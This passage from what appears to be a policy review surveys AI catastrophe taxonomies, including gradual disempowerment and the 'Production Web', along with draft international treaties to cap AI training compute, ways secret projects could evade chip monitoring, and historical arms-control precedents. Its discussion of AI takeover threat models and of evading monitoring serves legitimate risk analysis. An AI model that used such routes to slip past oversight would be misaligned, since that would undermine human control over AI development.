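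In her main example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can get in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

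Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a collapse could spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, since those economies recovered.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a path to existential catastrophe that needs no final shock. It argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither could function without human workers and taxpayers. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If machines do the work, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits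 can ignore its citizens, much as some oil-funded states do.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they depend on the state without the leverage they had over it as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper of 2002 was an early version of the idea.

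Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws. He adds that people act on what they expect, as when a false rumour causes a run on a healthy bank, so fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

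This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But resistance works partly because workers can strike and officials can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power. If they are right, people would have to resist early, while life still seemed to be improving.

### What humanity would lose

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies outcomes by what humanity permanently loses: its existence (extinction), its capacity to sustain a civilisation (irreversible collapse), or its influence over its own future (permanent disempowerment). These outcomes can overlap, and people could be disempowered while remaining healthy and rich.

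The paper also shows how to add up the risk without forgetting the quiet outcomes:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Here E is any of the three permanent losses, C is an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three losses if C happens. Suppose C has a 10% chance of happening, Q is 90%, and there is a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe. The total risk is then 1% + 3% = 4%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would remove only half a percentage point, because three-quarters of the risk comes from disempowerment without a catastrophe.

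The Production Web has a place in all of these schemes.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Place of the Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Accountability and intention | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause | AI race |
| Kasirzadeh | How the harm builds up | Accumulative, though with no obvious final shock |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence | Relative disempowerment, then absolute |
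| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Permanent loss | Disempowerment, then possibly extinction |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) describes six risks on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one system or many cause it. It treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved. This rating looks mistaken, because a plague would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. Such harm to outsiders is the main economic reason for a treaty.

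### Matching the agreement to the danger

A sudden loss of control would leave nobody time to respond, so the natural agreement would be to halt development or cap the capability of new systems. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed for decisive risks to those used to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. One capable developer outside the agreement might be enough to ruin everyone, as with Bostrom's self-copying robots.

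A cap on new systems does little to stop people from misusing those already on the internet. To reduce misuse, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and warn that AI could multiply that number. One country's restrictions on access achieve little if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, which makes access control close to a weakest-link problem.

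Competitors in a race may be willing to slow down if their rivals do too, so they need mutual limits that each side can check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even winning would solve less than racers expect, because AI creates several independent catastrophic risks. For example, a country that built an obedient AGI first would still face the risk of someone misusing it. If there were four such risks of 5% each, the total risk would be 18.5%, and a winner who eliminated one would still face 14.3%. The paper accepts that a country faces most of these risks even if only its rival races, but argues that the country's conduct affects whether its rival races.

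Organizational failures call for outside audits, strong information security and a workplace where staff can report problems. A company can take most of these measures by itself, but it may fear falling behind competitors, which is a reason to impose the same standards on all companies.

Preventing a gradual loss of human influence needs an agreement less like arms control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. Halting AI development would not be enough, since existing systems could keep replacing people. A country that acted alone to protect its institutions might also become poorer than its neighbours, leaving the strongest economies in the states whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be stopgaps at best, and say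 nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Audits of individual companies would not reveal a Production Web either. Critch and Russell therefore want one or more institutions to observe how automated systems interact worldwide and to check whether people could still shut them down. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

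### From a one-sentence warning to a draft treaty

In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) soon offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. The International AI Safety Report (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks but leaves policy to governments.

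The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers doubt that anyone will learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out what a ban might look like in practice. It cites a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

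Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country, and the halt might last for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The ban would cover a run like the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

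Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking the chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a set of 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. But someone who hid a hundred such sets and linked them well enough could reach 10^24 in two weeks. The coalition would therefore look for hidden chips using sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. This is feasible partly because few companies can make such chips.

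Better algorithms would weaken the cap. If the computing needed to train an equally capable system fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also bans some AI research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues hope most countries would join willingly, but their draft agreement allows for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project. This raises the same problem as Bostrom's proposal to use force against a state that refuses to join.

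A long agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms perhaps the closest precedent. It ran for fifteen years, with an option to extend, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead in AI is also about six months, so a similar clause would give China just enough warning to catch up. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing START, so an AI treaty meant to last for decades should also provide for the disappearance of one of its main parties.

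### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

Sceptics expect governments to cheat on an agreement, because a government that believes superintelligence is dangerous also knows what it could gain by being the only one to have it. A secret laboratory might need just a few buildings, and an algorithm fits on a memory stick. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a precedent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries that can each cheat in secret. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last only until month 18.9.

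For example, suppose that when a pause begins, a secret project would need twelve months to overtake the most advanced existing AI, and the other side would need six months to detect it and respond. If computing power doubles every year and the project speeds up in proportion, a project started one year into the pause would need only six months. After that point, a secret project could overtake the most advanced permitted AI before the other side could stop it.

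Gan's result is a strong argument against a pause that leaves chip production unrestricted. It is a weaker argument against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would track new chips and so limit how much the computing available to cheaters could grow. Gan also finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it catches up. That should make a pause somewhat easier for the leader to accept.

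Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could monitor it. Two of the facts it considers would help inspectors: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. But AI systems are likely to automate much of the research, and a secret project would then employ fewer people who might reveal it.

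Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could undermine their scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They treat the first problem as a reason to hurry, since chips may spread more widely and more companies may learn to make them. The sceptics have a good case against an indefinite ban that depends on finding every hidden research team, but a weaker one against a limit on large clusters of chips, because the clusters need a lot of electricity and the chips come from few suppliers.

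### Agreements between companies

AI companies could in principle slow down together without waiting for governments, and far fewer parties would have to agree. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A promise by several companies to delay their next models might make the world safer, but it would also spare them the cost of competing and keep better products from their customers.

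Supporters of joint slowdowns say the purpose is safety rather than profit. American courts have given that defence little weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court reasoned that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing antitrust law.

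A government could exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they can discuss how fast to develop their products, but they could also use those meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. A narrow exemption might cover only safety tests and the conditions for a pause, with a regulator present. American companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Where possible, this seems better than an exemption, because a law also binds companies that would not slow down voluntarily. Neither an exemption nor a national law would slow down foreign competitors.

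### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

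Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years, and safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,000. If she cares only about life expectancy, she should accept any risk of catastrophe up to 96% rather than never have it. She might still prefer to wait. If the risk is 20% now, she can expect 800 years without waiting. If five years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%, and she has a 1% chance of dying in each of those years, waiting raises her life expectancy to about 860 years. If the research would cut the risk only to 18%, waiting lowers it to about 785.

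Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Even this plan needs some coordination. The pause would come when the leading developer had the most to lose by waiting, and a leading developer with a close rival could hardly risk pausing unless the rival paused too.

The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, someone who counts only living people should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If future lives also count, and there are 10^16 of them (Bostrom's 2013 figure), a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the same delay.

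In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal point of view as well, but set it aside for reasons of length. In a discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor as a general argument for speed. In what is evidently his own reply, Bostrom says he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

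### Who would hold the power

A body that could stop AI development everywhere would itself be very powerful. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council. They could decide which training runs to approve, and other countries would have to trust them not to approve their own too readily.

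Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. MacAskill and Caplan disagree on the same question of whether a world authority or a race is more dangerous. The draft's methods also vary in how much power they give to those who enforce them. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre learns little about what citizens say to one another. Policing research is more intrusive because it relies on interviews and informers, and a government could use a vague ban to harass scientists it dislikes.

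Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries might eventually develop advanced AI in one joint public project, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would end the race between the member countries, but anyone who seized control of the project would have no comparable rival. Forethought warns against centralised projects for this reason in its report on coups.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a different way to share the benefits. People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies developing AGI, which would operate under the host country's rules. Other countries would then profit from the leader's success and have less reason to race against it. Their shares would not protect them if the host government took over the company.

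## How governments and the United Nations use the categories

Some governments have begun to use scholars' terms for existential risks, but so far they have mostly adopted the lists of hazards. Official texts hardly mention permanent stagnation and value lock-in, which matter a lot to Bostrom and MacAskill.

### The American law of 2022

In December 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. Its definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", the narrow reading that Greaves rejects. It defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. It did not set a minimum death toll, such as the scholars' thresholds of 10% and 25%.

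A third definition covers "global catastrophic and existential threats". Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. A threat can also qualify just by destroying critical infrastructure, which in American law means systems vital to the United States. A long blackout could count as a global threat even if it were confined to one country.

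Neither stagnation nor lock-in appears in the definitions or the examples. An unrecoverable collapse counts only as a global catastrophe, the same category as disasters from which the world might recover in twenty years. A permanent world dictatorship might count as "significant harm to human civilization", but none of the examples resembles one.

This could distort an official estimate. Suppose experts put the chance of extinction over thirty years at 0.5%, of unrecoverable collapse at 0.5%, of permanent world tyranny at 1%, and of a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers at 10%. Ord would report an existential risk of 2%. Under the Act, existential risk would be 0.5%, and the other 1.5 points would be included in a global catastrophic risk of 11.5%, most of it from recoverable catastrophes.

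The narrow definition has the advantage that officials can estimate the chance of extinction without first deciding what humanity ought to become. Cremer and Kemp want roughly this division of labour.

In June 2022, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have created a committee of government agencies. The final law instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including the under secretary of state for arms control. As codified in the U.S. Code, the law requires estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, and separate estimates for the most worrying threats where experts can credibly make them.

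The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out the first assessment. It covered six hazards, including AI, which Congress had not mentioned by name. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the department published the results about two weeks before 13 November 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline. The next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI.

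*Global existential risks* (2023), by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, keeps more of the original idea. It includes anything that could "permanently limit humanity's development", which covers stagnation and perhaps lock-in. But its list of the best-known risks, which runs from asteroids to lone bioterrorists, includes no regime or social order that might impose such a limit. The report also describes growing scepticism about the field after controversies involving some of the field's leading figures and donors, and leaves open how much attention governments should give these risks.

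### A list of 302 hazards

At the United Nations, the main call for more work on defining and identifying existential risks came from Secretary-General António Guterres in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his report on the future of international cooperation. In the central passage, quoted in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), Guterres uses the economists' argument about public goods and warns that a world that fails to supply them gets "global public 'bads'" instead. He adds that some of these risks are existential.

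Stauffer and colleagues wrote their briefing for the UN disaster office, with contributors from the International Science Council and several research centres. They started from a UN list of 302 hazards, including asteroids, floods, pesticides and computer viruses, and surveyed experts about which ones could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses, a literature review and two rounds of expert discussion.

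The survey produced ten hazards:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures of internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Asteroids are missing, although they are a standard example in the philosophical literature and algal blooms are not.

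The method partly explains this. Stauffer and colleagues ranked each hazard by the share of its respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 respondents for armed conflict thought so, and it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no, even though more people said yes to floods than to armed conflict. A hazard also needed only five responses to be ranked. If fifty hazards had five responses each, and 60% of experts thought each could escalate, the probability of all five respondents saying yes would be 0.6^5, or 8%. About four of the fifty would then score 100% by luck.

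The list is therefore weak evidence about which hazards are worst. Stauffer and colleagues say that it isn't exhaustive and use it mainly to find features that dangerous hazards share, such as exponential growth and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. Respondents also pointed out that the UN list lacked climate change and AI, which the briefing treats as drivers that can make many other hazards worse.

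Stauffer and colleagues chose to study how disasters escalate rather than how they end. Their approach is similar to that of Avin and colleagues, whom they cite, and to that of Liu, Lauta and Maas. Stauffer and colleagues define existential risk much as Sundaram and Mani do, which leaves out a stable dictatorship, although the Global Priorities Project report they cite lists global totalitarianism separately among the leading existential risks. The closest they come to lock-in is "irreversible systemic shifts in socioeconomic systems", which they illustrate with the lasting damage that wars cause.

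They also recommend that central parts of government handle these risks, because emergency and disaster agencies already have enough to do. The United States, however, had just assigned responsibility for them to its emergency managers.

In 2025 the UN disaster office (UNDRR) revised its list of hazards. The final version, *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), has 281. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a preliminary report on the revision by UNDRR and the International Science Council, describes new entries for technological hazards such as tunnel failure and several kinds of cyberattack, but none for AI.

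The original rules for the list make lock-in very hard to include. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have measurable limits in space and time, and be something people could act against before and after it happened. A permanent tyranny has no measurable limit in time, and people can do little about it once it has taken hold. The rules also left out underlying drivers such as climate change. They make sense for a list that disaster agencies use to record losses from floods and earthquakes, but such a list was bound to miss the less familiar half of Bostrom's classification.

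There is probably a political reason too. A UN body that listed permanent dictatorship as a threat to humanity would have to describe one, and the description might fit several member states.

### The Pact for the Future

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of 56 promised actions that grew out of *Our Common Agenda*. Its opening paragraphs warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". By adopting it, governments accepted the term and Bostrom's old point that people create the worst dangers. But the Pact doesn't define existential risk or sort it into classes. It doesn't mention stagnation or lock-in, unless one counts a warning about "a future of persistent crisis and breakdown".

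The Pact's practical commitments are modest. Guterres had proposed an "emergency platform" that would automatically bring together governments, UN agencies and companies in a severe global crisis. In the Pact, governments ask him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to such shocks within its existing authority. Some states feared that a standing emergency power would weaken their sovereignty. This outcome may reassure anyone who worries about a permanent world authority, but it also leaves the UN with little new power to respond to a catastrophe.

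Even so, Russia tried at the last minute to add a paragraph to the Pact against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and 143 countries voted for the motion, with seven against.

Governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel's forty members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. Every year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending policies. Their mandate excludes military AI, so much of the arms race is outside the panel's scope.

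The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was one of the two countries that voted against. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments exchange views at these meetings, but nothing said there binds them. The panel might still make a treaty easier to negotiate by giving governments an agreed account of the science, as the UN's climate panel did. But global emissions have risen considerably since the climate panel began reporting in 1990.

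*Solutions for frontier AI safety* proposes that a smaller group of countries cooperate on the science of making advanced AI safe, alongside the UN's efforts. Such a group can move faster than the UN, but it would do little about developers in countries outside it.

### What the UN talks about and what treaties cover

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential risks to measure how much attention the UN gave them. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The remaining 30 concerned other existential risks or existential risk in general.

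Ord's estimates put nuclear war at only about 0.6% of this century's existential risk (1 in 1,000 out of 1 in 6), and AI at more than half. If they are right, the UN's attention is badly out of proportion to the risks. But the count only measures wording, and World Health Organization officials can spend years preparing for pandemics without ever writing that one might end humanity. The study also predates the Pact and the AI panel, so the balance has probably shifted since.

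Boyd and Wilson want UN members to treat AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes as seriously as they already treat nuclear war and asteroids. Sundaram and Mani report two of Boyd and Wilson's explanations for why these risks are neglected. Many are recent, so rules have not caught up, and people who have survived a danger so far tend to assume they will keep surviving it.

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes mapped international governance for eight hazards and two drivers, meaning conditions that make catastrophes more likely. They found clusters of rules on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, but mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts, solar geoengineering, supervolcanoes, unknown risks, inequality and many kinds of ecological collapse.

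Even where rules exist, Kemp and Rhodes often doubt that they work. A later example is from 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and filed the treaty's first formal complaint with the Security Council. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Council rejected Russia's proposed investigation, largely for lack of evidence. Russia, like the United States, could have vetoed any investigation aimed at itself. The convention's final means of enforcement is therefore weakest against the states most able to build a large weapons programme.

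Pandemic rules have similar problems. The International Health Regulations legally bind nearly every country, but during COVID-19 many countries applied them only in part or ignored them. The World Health Assembly adopted a new pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. It put off the hardest question, which was how countries should share dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them.

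People can be protected from a risk even where the law has a gap. Kemp and Rhodes list asteroids as a gap, but two networks that grew out of UN recommendations in 2013 already coordinate the response to them. One tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the other plans space missions to deflect them. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and by late January 2025 they gave it more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It was big enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. The warning network alerted governments and organised more observations, which ruled out an impact. No treaty required anyone to help, and asteroid defence hardly needs one.

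Sundaram and Mani, citing Kemp and Rhodes's study, report that governments also manage drivers less well than individual hazards. This gap is the strongest practical argument for a general category of existential risk, because a ministry that deals only with disease will not notice that the same weakness in food supply would make both a pandemic and a nuclear war much worse.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed people who work on emerging technology in and around the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. They conclude that treating the governance of catastrophic risk as a single challenge is useful, although scepticism was one of the main themes of the interviews.

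### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, long before anyone used the term "existential risk", the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new UN commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The plan was the first test of whether governments would give up power to protect humanity.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, including uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The plan is probably the closest states have come to creating a world authority over a dangerous technology.

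Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to verify compliance. The UN commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

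Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

Suppose each side values a completed deal at 10, but loses 30 if it makes its concession and the other backs out. It should go first only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to follow. Neither government trusted the other nearly that much. If they had split the exchange into ten matched steps, a side cheated at the first step would have lost only 3, and a 25% chance of success would have been enough to make that step worth trying. Baruch's plan had stages, but American disarmament came at the end.

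The American side made agreement harder in other ways. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version, thought Baruch's additions on punishment and the veto would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But a more tactful offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

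Everyone present understood that atomic war could be a global disaster. The bomb's power was a reason to control it, but for Stalin it was a stronger reason to acquire one.

### Why great powers fail to act

The doctoral thesis *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), by Nathan Sears, whose framework for existential security appeared earlier, builds a general explanation from cases like this one. "Macrosecuritization" is the attempt to persuade states that something threatens all of humanity and therefore justifies extraordinary measures. It fails when people with authority make the case and the great powers still don't take those measures.

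Sears counts the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s as a failure, along with global warming, the more recent campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, and AI so far. The successes he lists include the ban on biological weapons, limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the protection of the ozone layer, and the response to nuclear winter in the 1980s.

Sears argues that two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. In one, the technology threatens humanity, so rivals should restrain it together, while in the other, the rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs the technology first. States act to protect humanity only when the great powers agree on the first account, and rivalry usually favours the second. Sears thinks the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which interests are strong within each country, and what individual leaders believe.

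This fits 1946 well. The balance of power was unusually unstable because the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and everybody expected that monopoly to end. It also suggests that warnings about superintelligent AI could backfire, because telling a government that AI might kill everyone also tells it that AI will be extremely powerful.

The theory's weakness is that Sears has only a handful of cases, and the result depends heavily on how he scores them. The ban on biological weapons could be scored as a success because it produced a treaty, or as a failure because the Soviet Union secretly ignored it. Efforts to limit global warming have failed if measured by emissions, although nearly every country has joined a climate treaty. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) gives a typically mixed assessment. It criticizes the UN and the climate talks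 for achieving little joint action that year, but welcomes a new fund to compensate poor countries for climate damage.

A simpler explanation is that states cooperate when they give up little by doing so. The table compares the failure to agree in 1946 with four agreements the great powers did reach.

| Case | What they had to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | American bombs, and Soviet secrecy and hopes of a bomb | No agreement |
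| Ban on nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Little, since tests could continue underground | Treaty held, but arsenals kept growing |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Weapons the United States had already renounced | Treaty without inspections, and large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Protection of the ozone layer, 1987 | Chemicals with cheap substitutes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | A whole class of modern nuclear missiles | 2,692 missiles destroyed, with inspectors on site |

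What governments had to give up explains the first four rows fairly well, without reference to humanity's survival. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, for example, his advisers considered them unreliable and thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. The arguments about survival were strongest in 1946, but they achieved nothing that year.

The 1987 missile treaty is much harder to explain this way. Both superpowers gave up weapons their generals valued, and the Soviet Union accepted the kind of intrusive inspection it had refused for forty years. The treaty also began a larger reduction in nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, after a series of treaties and some cuts that each side made on its own in 1991.

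Fear for humanity seems to have played a part in Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to make a deal with the United States. In 1985 he and Ronald Reagan jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he later said that scientists' models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But he also had a failing economy to rescue, and American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Nobody can say how far he would have gone without those pressures. At most, his case shows that a warning about human survival can help persuade a leader who already has other reasons to make a deal.

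Such warnings have done much less to preserve agreements. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In January 2022 the leaders of the five official nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence almost word for word. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Putin put his nuclear forces on alert.
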